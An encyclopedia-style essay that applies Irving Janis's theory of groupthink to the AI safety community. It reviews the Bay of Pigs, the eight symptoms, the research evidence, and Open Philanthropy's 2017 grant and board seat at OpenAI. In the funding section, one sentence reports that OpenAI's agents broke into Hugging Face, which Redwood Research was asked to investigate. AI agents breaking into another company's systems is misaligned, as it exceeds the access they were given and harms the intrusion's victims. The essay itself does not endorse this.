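# Janis's symptoms of groupthink and the AI safety community

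## Janis's theory and the community it is applied to

Groupthink, in social psychology, is a failure of collective judgment in which the members of a close group want agreement so much that they stop weighing their options realistically. The American psychologist Irving Janis (1918–1990), who spent most of his career at Yale, gave the word this meaning in 1971 and listed eight symptoms for recognizing it. Writers soon began to use the word more broadly than his theory did. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, notes with some exasperation that they have blamed it for events as different as the Salem witch trials and the invasion of Iraq.

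The AI safety community consists of the people, funders, institutes and lab teams whose main aim is to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI. Small groups make many of its most important decisions, and their members often know one another well, share a philosophy and believe that the stakes are extreme. Janis expected groupthink in such circumstances, though he did not think it inevitable, and he meant something more specific by the term than agreement among friends.

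### The puzzle of the Bay of Pigs

In April 1961 about 1,400 Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, according to the US National Archives' *The Ex-Men Did It* (2021). The CIA had organized the landing, with President Kennedy's approval, to bring down Fidel Castro. According to the Kennedy Library's history, *The Bay of Pigs*, the CIA sent obsolete bombers, painted to look Cuban, which missed many of their targets. Photographs of the repainted planes revealed the American role. Cuban aircraft sank two escort ships, Castro ordered some 20,000 troops toward the beach, and the invasion collapsed within days.

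Janis's 1971 *Psychology Today* essay, *Groupthink*, opens with the question Kennedy asked after the Bay of Pigs invasion: "How could we have been so stupid?" Stupidity was plainly not the explanation, since Kennedy's advisers were highly able and included Dean Rusk, Robert McNamara, McGeorge Bundy and the historian Arthur Schlesinger. Janis also doubted that individual moods or blind spots could explain the decision by themselves.

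Janis's own answer came to him in a seminar on the psychology of small groups. According to the Yale Alumni Magazine's *A brief history of groupthink*, he had been wondering how the men who approved the Bay of Pigs landing could fall for a "stupid, patchwork plan", and he suggested to his students that the White House might have behaved like the groups of ordinary citizens he studied. Those groups tended to drift into agreement when their members had a strong feeling of "we". Janis then spent two years studying the records of the Bay of Pigs and other American failures: the unreadiness at Pearl Harbor, the Korean War and the escalation in Vietnam. For contrast he looked at two successes, the Marshall Plan and the Cuban missile crisis. Kennedy relied on essentially the same men in the missile crisis as in the Bay of Pigs, so the difference had to lie in how they worked together.

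Janis used "groupthink" for how members of a close group think when their striving for agreement, which he called "concurrence-seeking", grows so strong that it tends to crowd out a realistic appraisal of the alternatives. He modeled the word on the vocabulary of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and wanted the sinister overtone, because he thought the process damaged moral judgment as well as accuracy. He did not think every close group suffers from it. He wrote that most in-groups show a symptom or two from time to time without much harm to the final decision, and that a group with clear roles and a tradition of critical inquiry probably decides better than any of its members would alone.

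### The eight symptoms

Janis gave the symptoms in this order.

1. Illusion of invulnerability. Members share a sense of safety that reassures them about obvious dangers and draws them into extraordinary risks. Shortly before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Admiral Kimmel, the naval commander there, heard from his intelligence chief that the Navy had lost radio contact with Japan's aircraft carriers. He joked that they might be rounding Diamond Head, the headland beside Honolulu, without anyone knowing. They were in fact steaming toward him.

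2. Collective rationalization. Members together construct reasons to discount warnings, so that they can recommit themselves to a past decision without reopening its assumptions. Townsend Hoopes, acting secretary of the Air Force under President Johnson, saw a gift for "instant rationalization" in Johnson's adviser Walt Rostow, who would pick encouraging scraps out of new reports on Vietnam and, if there were none, invent plausible forecasts.

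3. Belief in the group's inherent morality. Members take the group's goodness for granted and so overlook the ethical consequences of what it does. The evidence usually lies in what nobody says. Kennedy invited Senator William Fulbright to put his misgivings about the Cuban plan to the assembled advisers, and when Fulbright had finished, the president went on to the next item without asking for reactions.

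4. Stereotypes of outsiders. Members see opposing leaders as too evil to negotiate with, or too weak and stupid to resist. Kennedy's advisers assumed that a surprise strike by old bombers would wipe out Castro's air force, that his army could not dislodge a small brigade, and that he would fail to put down uprisings. Janis put much of the blame on faulty intelligence. His complaint was that none of the advisers questioned the CIA about any of it.

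5. Direct pressure on dissenters. Members lean on anyone who expresses doubt about a shared belief. Johnson's aide Bill Moyers, who had doubts about the war in Vietnam, came into a meeting to hear the president hail him as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing".

6. Self-censorship. Members keep quiet about their misgivings and play down their importance. Schlesinger had sent Kennedy and Rusk a memorandum with strong objections to the landing, yet in the meetings he raised only "a few timid questions", for which he afterwards reproached himself bitterly.

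7. Illusion of unanimity. Members take silence for consent and believe that everyone agrees. Schlesinger remembered "a curious atmosphere of assumed consensus", although Kennedy, Rusk and McNamara held widely different assumptions about the plan they were approving.

8. Mindguards. A member takes it upon himself to keep unwelcome information from the leader or the group. At a birthday party for his wife, Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and the president's brother, drew Schlesinger aside and asked why he opposed the invasion. He listened, told him that the president had made up his mind, and added: "Don't push it any further."

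In his 1982 book, Janis sorted the same eight symptoms into three types, as *Diverse Perspectives on the Groupthink Theory* (Rose, 2011) describes. The illusion of invulnerability and belief in the group's inherent morality are ways of overestimating the group. Rationalization and stereotyping are forms of closed-mindedness. The other four are pressures toward uniformity.

### Suppression without a censor

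Janis attributed these symptoms to closeness within a group rather than to fear of a domineering boss. He cited studies in which people who feel more accepted by a group conform less for the sake of appearances, since they have less to fear from speaking up. But he thought that a different kind of conformity grows as the group gets closer. Each member absorbs its norms, feels an inner compulsion to avoid disunity, and comes to believe in whatever the leader or the majority proposes. Janis called this a "non-deliberate suppression of critical thought" and distinguished it from deliberate suppression under threat of punishment. The Northern Rockies Fire Science Network's library catalog quotes him as writing that members keep up their team spirit by "unconsciously developing a number of shared illusions".

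A document in the National Archives shows that, in the weeks before the landing, discussion of contingency plans in the exile brigade was kept from anyone below the battalion commanders to "avoid defeatist talk". Schlesinger was under no such restriction in the cabinet room. He had already given the president his objections in writing, but he still could not bring himself to press them aloud. He blamed "the circumstances of the discussion."

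Pressure on dissenters and mindguarding fit this picture less well, because they are things one member does to another, but Janis's examples of them are mostly mild. The historian James Thomson, who had worked in both the State Department and the White House, described how Johnson's circle "domesticated" a doubter by making him feel at home as long as he kept his doubts from outsiders and didn't challenge the fundamental assumptions. Moyers could oppose the bombing in front of the president, who had a nickname for him.

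Janis's claim was about people who could speak freely but had little wish to. A researcher who hides a doubt for fear of losing a grant is responding to an ordinary incentive instead, though a group of such people may decide just as badly as Kennedy's group did. The difference matters for any later use of the theory, but minutes and public statements seldom show which of the two has happened.

### From conditions to a bad outcome

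The symptoms come in the middle of a longer chain, which Aldag and Fuller (1993) lay out in five steps in *Beyond Fiasco*, adapting a diagram that Janis published with Leon Mann in 1977.

Janis's theory starts with the conditions that lead to groupthink. The first is cohesion, meaning that members value one another and want to belong. Janis held that cohesion was necessary but not sufficient. The second is faults in how the group is organized. The group may be cut off from outside opinion, its leader may state a preference early, it may have no habit of methodical inquiry, and its members may share a background and an ideology. The third is stress from the situation. The group faces an outside threat, nobody expects to find a better solution than the leader's, and the members' confidence is low because they have recently failed, find the task too hard, or see no option that is morally right.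 Aldag stresses that Janis reserved the theory for such "hot" decisions and did not apply it to routine business.

A leader can discourage dissent without meaning to. By Janis's account, Kennedy asked more skeptical questions about the Bay of Pigs landing than anyone else. But at every meeting he let the CIA representatives rebut each doubt immediately, and he never asked whether others shared it. When he called for votes at the most important meeting, he passed over Schlesinger, the only person present whose serious misgivings he knew about.

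These conditions lead to the second step, the striving for agreement. Janis explained it as mutual support among people who share responsibility for a grave decision and help one another keep their self-esteem and composure. The symptoms, which are the third step, serve the same purpose. A sense of invulnerability calms anxiety about risk, belief in the group's morality wards off guilt and shame, and seeing the enemy as contemptible makes the mission feel nobler. Mutual support also explains why harsh policies can bring a group closer together instead of splitting it. The more a decision troubles the members' consciences, the more each one depends on the others to see himself as a decent person.

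The decision defects, which are faults in how the group chooses, come fourth. The group discusses few options, often only two. It does not reconsider its first choice when it learns of new risks, and it spends little time on whether a rejected option could be made to work. It does not ask the experts in its own organizations. Rusk's intelligence chief, Roger Hilsman, objected to the landing, and Rusk did not pass the objection on. Members welcome facts that favor the plan and ignore the rest, and they prepare nothing for foreseeable setbacks. Janis listed these six defects in 1971, and his later model adds a seventh, a failure to think through the group's objectives.

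The last step in Janis's theory is a low probability of a good outcome. A group can reason badly and be lucky, or reason well and fail, so a disaster does not by itself show that groupthink came before it. Later experiments have given only patchy support to the full chain of steps.

### The AI safety community

People in AI safety think that future AI systems could do catastrophic harm, including human extinction, and that work done now can reduce the risk. The field differs from AI ethics, whose scholars deal mainly with present harms such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated corporate power.

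Much of the AI safety community's early money and staff came from effective altruism (EA). The Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is effective altruism?* describes the movement as using evidence and reason to work out how to benefit others as much as possible, and acting on the answer. Effective altruists first concentrated on global poverty. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) traces their turn to AI to the reasoning that the technology might enormously improve human life or end it, so steering it safely could do more good than almost anything else. Many of them also hold to longtermism, the view that positively influencing the far future is a key moral priority, which makes the outcome of AI matter even more to them.

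The community includes research nonprofits such as Redwood Research and METR, which test AI systems or study ways to keep them under control. Policy institutes such as the Centre for the Governance of AI write for governments, while advocacy groups such as Pause AI campaign in public. Training programs bring in newcomers, and some university groups and government bodies, notably Britain's AI Security Institute, do closely related work. By a rough count, about 1,100 people worked full time at such organizations in 2025, some 600 of them on technical research. The count leaves out academics who work on the same problems but don't call their work AI safety. Most of the organizations had twenty people or fewer, so they were closer in size to a cabinet meeting than the field's total suggests.

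Another part of the community works inside frontier labs, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable. The closest case is Anthropic. Vox reports that in the mid-2010s the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei lived in an EA group house with Holden Karnofsky, one of the movement's founders, whom Daniela married in 2017. Both Amodeis worked at OpenAI. In 2020 they came to think the company reckless, and they left with about fifteen colleagues to start Anthropic. Despite these ties, people in and around the movement disagree about Anthropic. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer close to the movement, believes that it will probably get everyone killed.

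Karnofsky also links the community to its largest funder. He co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007. Its partnership with Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, grew into Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. That year it gave about $400 million to AI safety, according to an estimate in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for grant seekers and grantmakers. The next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, moved about $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose money comes from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, about $35 million. Many of these figures are best guesses, and some dollars are counted twice because funders give to one another. Even so, Coefficient Giving supplied more than two thirds of the total. Safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences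 between 2019 and 2026 also credit Open Philanthropy 120 times, and no other philanthropic funder more than about ten.

New money is coming from the labs. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values at $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees will also have fortunes to give, but most of their shares are locked up until spring 2027 and nobody knows which causes they will choose. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, sees a conflict in this. Redwood Research, which is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, was one of two outside groups that OpenAI asked to investigate after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts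 AI models. If future grants like this depend on the share prices of AI companies, independent scrutiny of those companies will depend on them too.

The community conducts most of its discussion in writing that anyone can read, mainly on LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and the Effective Altruism Forum. Lightcone Infrastructure, which raises money on the grant platform Manifund, runs the first two forums and Lighthaven, a conference venue in Berkeley. Lightcone's head, Oliver Habryka, announced a new grant program in 2026 with initial money from Tallinn and Moskovitz, among others. The people who run the forums, make grants and apply for them overlap considerably.

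Janis's theory fits the small groups within the AI safety community better than it fits the community as a whole. Nonprofit boards, grant teams and lab leaderships make decisions together, and they are the "small, cohesive groups" that Janis expected to be at risk in business and other fields as well as in government. Around them is a loose movement of thousands of people, most of whom have never met and who decide nothing together. A few scholars have extended the theory to larger bodies; one case study in Rose's review applies it to the 1999 baseball umpires' strike. But a movement has no meeting at which doubters can keep quiet, and people in this one argue in public every day. It is also hard to tell who belongs to the movement. Of 954 safety papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2026, only about 150 had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organization or funder.

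The movement may still matter to the theory because it can supply some of the conditions for groupthink. Members of boards and grant teams that recruit from it will tend to share an ideology, and often friends and funders, before their first meeting. Janis counted that kind of similarity among the faults that make groupthink more likely. Evidence of the symptoms themselves has to come from what particular people did when making a decision.

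## How to test a community for groupthink

Janis drew his eight symptoms from a handful of government decisions whose results he already knew. Before looking for these symptoms in other groups, it helps to know how well later research has supported the theory and how researchers have decided whether a group had a symptom.

Researchers have cited the theory far more often than they have tested it. Turner and Pratkanis (1998), in *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, put the number of empirical studies in the theory's first 25 years at fewer than two dozen. They attribute the small number to the difficulty of studying groups and to the theory itself, which has many variables and defines few of them precisely enough to measure.

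### Tests on historical decisions

In 1979 the psychologist Philip Tetlock scored the public statements of leading decision makers in three of Janis's failures (Korea, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam) and in his two successes. Janis's theory predicted that the leaders in the failures would talk about the issues more simplistically, praise their own side more and disparage their opponents more. *Alive and Well after 25 Years* (Esser, 1998), a largely favorable review of the research, reports that the first two predictions held, but that these leaders were no harsher about their opponents. According to Aldag and Fuller, Tetlock suspected that his method was the reason, because what officials say in public may reveal little about how they see an enemy. The same caution applies to a community that outsiders know mainly through its forum posts and open letters.

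Tetlock returned to the subject in 1992 with four colleagues and a more elaborate method, the Q-sort, in which a rater arranges a fixed set of statements about a group from the least to the most characteristic of it. They applied it to seven decisions that Janis had analyzed, including the Watergate cover-up, and three that he had only suspected of groupthink. The raters described each group as historians of the case had portrayed it, and the team compared the results with ideal profiles of a groupthink group and a vigilant one. The results supported all seven of Janis's classifications. Of the three suspected cases, the British cabinet's appeasement of Nazi Germany also looked like groupthink, but two American rescue missions, for the crew of the ship *Mayaguez* and for the hostages in Iran, did not.

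The team then used the ten cases to test Janis's chain of causes. Faults in how a group was organized, such as insulation from outsiders or a leader who pushed his own view, were strongly associated with striving for agreement. That striving was associated with the symptoms of groupthink, and the symptoms with poor decision-making. Cohesion and outside stress were only weakly linked to the rest. Ten cases are a small sample for a statistical model with so many steps, but other work supports the finding on cohesion. The psychologist Clark McCauley reviewed Janis's cases in 1989 and counted eight decisions, all made by cohesive groups, and two of them were good. Cohesion may still be necessary for groupthink, as Janis held, but finding it in a group is only weak evidence of groupthink.

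The studies disagree about the effect of a shared background and ideology. McCauley found that similarity among members was one of the best predictors of groupthink, along with insulation and a leader who promotes his own solution. *Antecedents of groupthink* (Schafer and Crichlow, 1996) examined 19 Cold War crises and found that faulty decisions were associated with the leader's style and a lack of methodical procedure, but not with similarity among members. An earlier study of the same crises, by Janis, Gregory Herek and Paul Huth, found that the outcome was worse for American interests when a group showed more decision defects, which is some of the better support for the theory.

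### Tests in the laboratory

Rose describes a typical experiment as one in which three to six people, often students, work on a problem for 20 to 40 minutes while researchers vary one or two of Janis's conditions. Leadership has given the most consistent results. *Testing the groupthink model* reports an experiment in which groups whose leaders promoted their own solutions showed more symptoms, discussed fewer facts and decided faster. Aldag and Fuller give less weight to such findings, because a leader who closes off discussion will, almost by definition, have a group that considers few options.

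Laboratory studies also give weak support to the idea that cohesion leads to groupthink. In one 1985 experiment, students who had worked together for 15 weeks shared more information than strangers did, contrary to what Janis would have expected. Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992), in *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, tried harder to create the close, anxious groups he had in mind. They had members wear group labels and discuss what they had in common, and they warned some groups that a video of a poor performance would be used in training classes. Close groups under this threat made poor decisions, but so did groups with neither closeness nor threat. In a further experiment, close and threatened groups did better if they had an excuse ready in case they failed. Turner's team concluded that groupthink is a way for a group to protect its good opinion of itself. However, members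 of close groups reported less self-censorship than members of the other groups.

The widest test is Park's (2000) *A comprehensive empirical investigation of the relationships among variables of the groupthink model*. Park filmed 64 groups of four people as they role-played a difficult decision for 50 minutes, and measured all 24 variables in the theory. Only 2 of 23 predictions held. According to Aldag, seven others were significant in the opposite direction, which leaves 14 with no clear result. Park wrote that Janis was "only partially correct", which Aldag considers far too generous. But Park assembled the groups for the exercise and their choices had no real consequences, whereas Janis wrote about close groups under severe stress. The negative results may mean that the theory is wrong or that the experiment failed to produce the conditions for groupthink.

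Esser and Aldag read this record in opposite ways, though they dispute few of the facts. Esser accepts that mutual liking is a poor predictor of groupthink and that experimenters haven't settled how to measure most of the variables. But he counts ten well-documented cases of groupthink and five of careful choice. He thinks it is too early to accept or discard the theory, and he values it for the testable ideas it keeps producing. Aldag and Fuller knew of no study in which every result agreed with the model, and in 2022 Aldag still attributed the model's popularity to "faith, subjective perception, and retrospective sensemaking". Both readings are consistent with the modest conclusion that a group with an overbearing leader and no orderly procedure tends to consider less before it decides.

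### Janis's all-symptoms rule

Janis wrote in 1989 that anyone applying his theory had to find "practically all the symptoms" of groupthink, not just a few of the eight. They also had to show that the prior conditions were present and that the expected decision defects followed.

Aldag and Fuller contrast this strong reading with a weak one, which requires only some of the features. They object that almost any group would meet the weak one, since members of most groups feel some pressure to agree and believe, sometimes correctly, that their decision is right. Self-censorship and mindguards do more to distinguish groupthink from ordinary discussion. Esser prefers a middle position. He treats groupthink as a syndrome that is easier to identify when more of its features are present, and points out that some features cannot arise in some cases, such as stereotyping opponents in a group that has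 none.

By Janis's rule, three or four well-documented symptoms do not amount to groupthink, though each may be a fault worth correcting. The eight symptoms also may not be independent of one another. Gregory Moorhead and John Montanari gave 197 people a questionnaire about all eight and found four clusters of answers that rose and fell together. A sense of invulnerability went with a low view of outsiders, and belief in the group's morality went with feelings of unanimity and with rationalization. Esser ran a similar analysis on a different questionnaire and found three clusters.

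### Rules for counting evidence

Researchers who apply the symptoms loosely find them almost everywhere. Rose lists eight case studies that looked only at the symptoms, and in five of them the researchers found all eight symptoms. He describes three of those five as high-level reviews. One concerned the failed attempt to rescue the hostages in Iran. Tetlock's team examined that decision more systematically and found that it did not fit groupthink.

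Thomas Hensley and Glen Griffin set stricter rules in their 1986 study of the trustees of Kent State University, who had decided to build a gymnasium annex on part of the site where National Guard troops had shot students in 1970. They counted a symptom as present only if they had at least two examples of it, and they did not count one example toward two symptoms. They drew on many kinds of material, including minutes, interviews and news reports, and dropped evidence from one source if another source questioned it. Even under these rules, they found seven of the eight symptoms, all but the illusion of unanimity.

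Hensley and Griffin's rules exclude weak evidence, but they do not require anyone to look for evidence against groupthink. Esser and Lindoerfer (1989) counted evidence for and against it in *Groupthink and the space shuttle challenger accident*. They went through the official report on the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* and marked each relevant statement as a positive or negative instance of groupthink. About two thirds of the 88 statements were positive, and the positive share rose during the 24 hours before the launch.

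Aldag and Fuller are not convinced. Opinions converge before most decisions, good or bad, so a rising share of agreement may show only that the launch was near. Esser and Lindoerfer admitted that they had no comparison group, so they could not say whether the report on another bad decision would have given the same ratio. The coding also varies between readings. Esser and Lindoerfer found evidence of an illusion of invulnerability in the *Challenger* report, but Esser did not find it when he reanalyzed the accident in 1995. Another team, working mainly from the same report, found all eight symptoms.

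### What one sighting is worth

A hypothetical example shows why the missing comparison matters. Suppose 30 of every 100 decision-making groups suffer from groupthink, and a particular symptom appears in 80% of those groups and 60% of sound ones. The symptom will then appear in 24 groupthink groups and 42 sound groups. Since 24 of these 66 groups suffer from groupthink, seeing the symptom once raises the probability of groupthink from 30% to about 36%.

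This calculation is easier to repeat using odds. A probability of 30% means odds of 3 to 7. Each sighting multiplies the odds by 80/60, or 4/3, so one sighting gives 4 to 7, which is 36% again. Six sightings multiply the odds by 4/3 six times, or by about 5.6, giving odds of about 2.4 to 1, a probability of about 71%.

That figure is right only if the six sightings are independent. If six people describe the same tense meeting, the observer has six accounts of one event, and the probability should stay near 36%. If the accounts come from two separate events, it should be about 43%. Hensley and Griffin's ban on using an example twice partly prevents observers from counting one event several times. An observer also has to check whether examples that look different go back to the same event, because this community writes so much that a single quarrel can produce dozens of posts.

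A symptom is also stronger evidence of groupthink if it is rare in sound groups. If mindguards appeared in 40% of groupthink groups and only 10% of sound ones, seeing one would raise the probability of groupthink from 30% to 63%. An observer who could have seen the common symptom and did not should lower the estimate from 30% to about 18%, but only if the symptom would have been visible. According to Esser, Park noted in an earlier review that most of the symptoms are feelings or private acts, and that the best way to find out about them is to ask the members.

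### Clear, partial and not shown

Hensley and Griffin's rules, together with Esser and Lindoerfer's count of evidence on both sides, give a workable standard for judging each symptom.

A symptom is **clear** if at least two separate events show it in an identifiable group that was making or shaping a decision, no reliable source disputes those events, and they outweigh the counter-instances. A counter-instance is a documented act that would be unexpected from a group with the symptom, such as publishing its own doubts.

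It is **partial** if only one event passes that test, or if several do but another explanation or the counterexamples are about as strong.

A symptom is **not shown** if no example satisfies the rules or if the counter-instances clearly outweigh the examples. It may still be present, since members who keep their doubts to themselves leave no record of them.

Each event counts toward at most one symptom. Weighing the evidence still takes judgment, and two careful people may differ, as the readings of the *Challenger* report did. Even if all eight symptoms were clearly present, that would not establish groupthink by Janis's rule unless they occurred in the same group, along with the prior conditions and the decision defects.

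### Hindsight

Aldag and Fuller cite evidence that people who learn a decision turned out badly infer that the group's decision process was poor. Janis knew how his cases had ended, and the raters for Tetlock's Q-sort worked from accounts by historians who also knew the outcomes.

*Groupthink, Bay of Pigs, and Watergate Reconsidered* (1998) notes that Nixon's advisers nearly succeeded in covering up Watergate, which Janis considered his best case of groupthink. If they had succeeded, their discussions would have been the same, but Janis might never have written about them.

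The results of many of the AI safety community's decisions are still unsettled. People who already believe it was a mistake to support or found an AI company can easily see rationalization in every argument for doing so, while people who think it was wise can easily overlook real rationalization. A fairer test is to examine what members knew at the time, which objections they heard and how they answered them. It also helps to examine decisions that turned out well, because a symptom that is just as common in those decisions does little to explain the bad ones.

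### A movement is not a committee

Researchers have disagreed about who belonged to a group even when it met in the White House, and their judgments of its cohesion depended on whom they counted. The psychologist Bertram Raven analyzed the Watergate cover-up in 1974 and found that the 12 members of Nixon's circle had little liking for one another and little team spirit, although they badly wanted to belong. Janis replied that the real decision-makers were five men, who got on well enough at the time of the crucial decisions.

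Symptoms are harder to attribute to a single group in a movement of thousands. One funder's overconfidence, a forum user's rudeness to a critic and a lab manager's silence about a risk might each be a symptom, but no one group had all three. Someone who searches a large community for eight kinds of bad behavior will probably find all eight somewhere, as they would in a large company or university.

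The same group can also decide well on one occasion and badly on another. McCauley split the missile crisis into two decisions. Kennedy's advisers settled quickly on a tough military response, which McCauley considered groupthink, and then very carefully weighed the forms that response could take. A test should therefore assess a single decision by a single group.

### Other reasons to agree

Agreement often has a simpler cause than groupthink, because people who have read the same good evidence may reach the same conclusion without any pressure. The best check is whether members can state the strongest case against their view, and whether they have changed their minds when the evidence changed. Cooperation can also improve judgment. *What Makes Foreign Policy Teams Tick* (Horowitz, Stewart and colleagues, 2018) used a US government forecasting tournament that randomly assigned volunteers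 to work alone or in teams on questions such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear device by a given date. The teams were more accurate than the individuals, and the more cooperative teams were more accurate than the less cooperative ones. Unlike people who forecast a catastrophe from AI, those forecasters learned their scores when each question closed.

Horowitz and colleagues cite research showing that groups tend to favor information everybody already has over information only one member has. A group of friendly, honest people can therefore miss an important fact even if none of them is trying to preserve harmony.

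Self-selection could also explain a community's agreement. People who think AI may cause a catastrophe are more likely to join organizations that try to prevent one, so they agree before they meet. Their unanimity may then be real, whereas Janis's illusion of unanimity requires hidden disagreement. To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know what members believed before they joined and what people who left or never joined believe now. Self-selection does not rule out groupthink, since members who agreed from the start can still silence the few who develop doubts.

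Whyte's theory of prospect polarization, which Aldag and Fuller describe, explains bad gambles differently. People who see their options as losses tend to take risks, and discussion pushes a group further in the direction it already leans. A group that expects disaster unless it acts could therefore adopt a reckless plan even if everyone spoke freely.

Members may also keep quiet to protect their income or careers. McCauley concluded that at least two of Janis's classic cases, the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam, involved compliance, in which members agreed in public without being persuaded in private. Turner and Pratkanis report Roderick Kramer's related argument that a wish to keep political power can produce what looks like groupthink in government. In AI safety the pressure could come from a grant, a visa, shares in a lab or the hope of a job at one. The most useful evidence comes from comparing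 what people say under their own names with what they say in anonymous surveys, or what employees say before and after they leave and sell their shares. If they speak freely once their income no longer depends on the group, the incentive to keep quiet is the more likely explanation. If they still defend the group's decision and cannot recall anyone objecting, Janis's explanation becomes more plausible, but so does the possibility that they were simply convinced.

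## Illusion of invulnerability: influence over OpenAI, 2017 to 2023

The illusion of invulnerability is a shared overconfidence that leads a group to take extraordinary risks and keeps it from responding to clear warnings. Janis saw it in Kennedy's advisers, who assumed they could hide the American role in the Bay of Pigs landing. They kept assuming this even after news of the plan had begun to leak, and they never considered how the rest of the world would react. Bill Moyers remembered a quiet confidence among Johnson's advisers that the North Vietnamese would back down at the critical moment: "it was never bragged about, it was just there."

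Janis's illusion of invulnerability concerns a group's confidence in its own plans, so people who fear AI can still show it by overestimating their power to steer those who build it. The best-documented case is the AI safety community's attempt to influence OpenAI from the inside. It began with a grant in 2017 and largely collapsed in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within days.

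A risky decision does not by itself show the symptom. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time of the grant, said in a January 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, that his job was to find ten things to do and have nine of them "fail embarrassingly" in case the tenth made up for the rest. A funder who reasons this way expects most projects to fail and says so.

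People who knowingly make a long-shot bet can usually say roughly what the odds are, how the bet might fail and what would persuade them to stop, but people who feel invulnerable don't think they need to consider those questions. Karnofsky's arithmetic, however, assumes that a failed grant wastes money and does no other harm. A funder who overlooks the damage that failure could cause is too optimistic, however low he puts the odds of success.

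### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit, founded two years earlier to build safe AI and spread its benefits widely. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving it $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee its work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

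Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It wanted to be close to one of the few organizations that were openly trying to build transformative AI, were advancing the field and employed top researchers. It thought such organizations would be essential for doing useful safety research, making the subject respectable and shaping policy if powerful AI came soon, and it judged that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted the description best. It thought it "fairly likely" that, if transformative AI arrived within twenty years, OpenAI would be extraordinarily important and have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk, a forecast that has held up very well.

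Open Philanthropy judged OpenAI's leaders more generously, writing that they appeared to be "highly value-aligned with us". The two organizations had once disagreed about strategy, with OpenAI stressing broad distribution of AI and Open Philanthropy thinking that some breakthroughs might need to stay secure to prevent accidents and misuse. By 2017 Open Philanthropy was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements", though it added that the two sides had started from different assumptions and that it would not be surprised by disagreements later.

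OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. Its staff then visited OpenAI's office, talked to OpenAI's leaders, other AI labs and safety organizations, and consulted its own technical advisers. Two of those advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed all of this and counted the existing "informal relationships" as an advantage because they would make communication easier.

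It also wrote that it had judged OpenAI and DeepMind the best candidates largely on its technical advisers' views. It did not say which advisers, so the two OpenAI researchers may have had little or a great deal of influence on that judgment. In Janis's theory, such ties are conditions for groupthink rather than symptoms of it.

Open Philanthropy also planned to judge the partnership by whether it had changed OpenAI's actions or Open Philanthropy's own views, whether OpenAI was still a leading research group, and how closely the two agreed on the risks. It would hold informal reviews every year and a deeper one at the end of the three years. Before any renewal, it would ask whether OpenAI was a significant positive force for reducing risk, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping OpenAI become one.

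Open Philanthropy does not appear to have published the results of any of these reviews. Years later, people in the effective altruism movement were still asking what it had done with the seat. One defender of the grant, who had discussed it with Karnofsky, said Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and urged the other leaders to spend time on them. The defender was unsure how much more anyone could legally say. Another participant remembered an Open Philanthropy employee saying that the seat had led to good changes that a confidentiality agreement kept her from describing. Directors have duties of confidentiality, so the silence is not evidence that the bet failed, but outsiders can't check whether it succeeded.

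### The price of the seat

The blogger Ben Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) disputed the view that $30 million was remarkably cheap for a seat on the board of a billion-dollar organization. If the sum was only about 3% of what OpenAI would eventually have, he reasoned, OpenAI must have wanted something other than money, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He had in mind a newcomer who, a year later, wanted to help with AI safety, saw OpenAI on Open Philanthropy's list and took that as a recommendation.

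Several readers thought Hoffman was treating an ordinary partnership as a social maneuver. OpenAI might have wanted Karnofsky's advice, or the two sides might have seen the three years as a trial. One commenter pointed out that OpenAI's billion dollars was only a pledge, so $30 million could be a sizable share of the cash it had. Hoffman replied that this would make the grant worse, because Open Philanthropy would then be substantially enlarging an organization he thought was increasing the danger.

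The commenter seems to have been right about the money. Elon Musk was OpenAI's main funder in its nonprofit years, and *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) puts his total contribution at about $38 million, so $30 million was not a token payment. Hoffman's worry about enlarging OpenAI therefore deserves more weight than his argument based on the low price.

The grant's defenders answer that OpenAI would have existed anyway. The defender who had discussed the grant with Karnofsky, and had also reread correspondence from the time, put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without it at effectively zero. In this defender's view, OpenAI would probably have sought investors sooner and set up its for-profit arm earlier, or its first backers would have given more. The defender even hoped that the grant had slowed things down.

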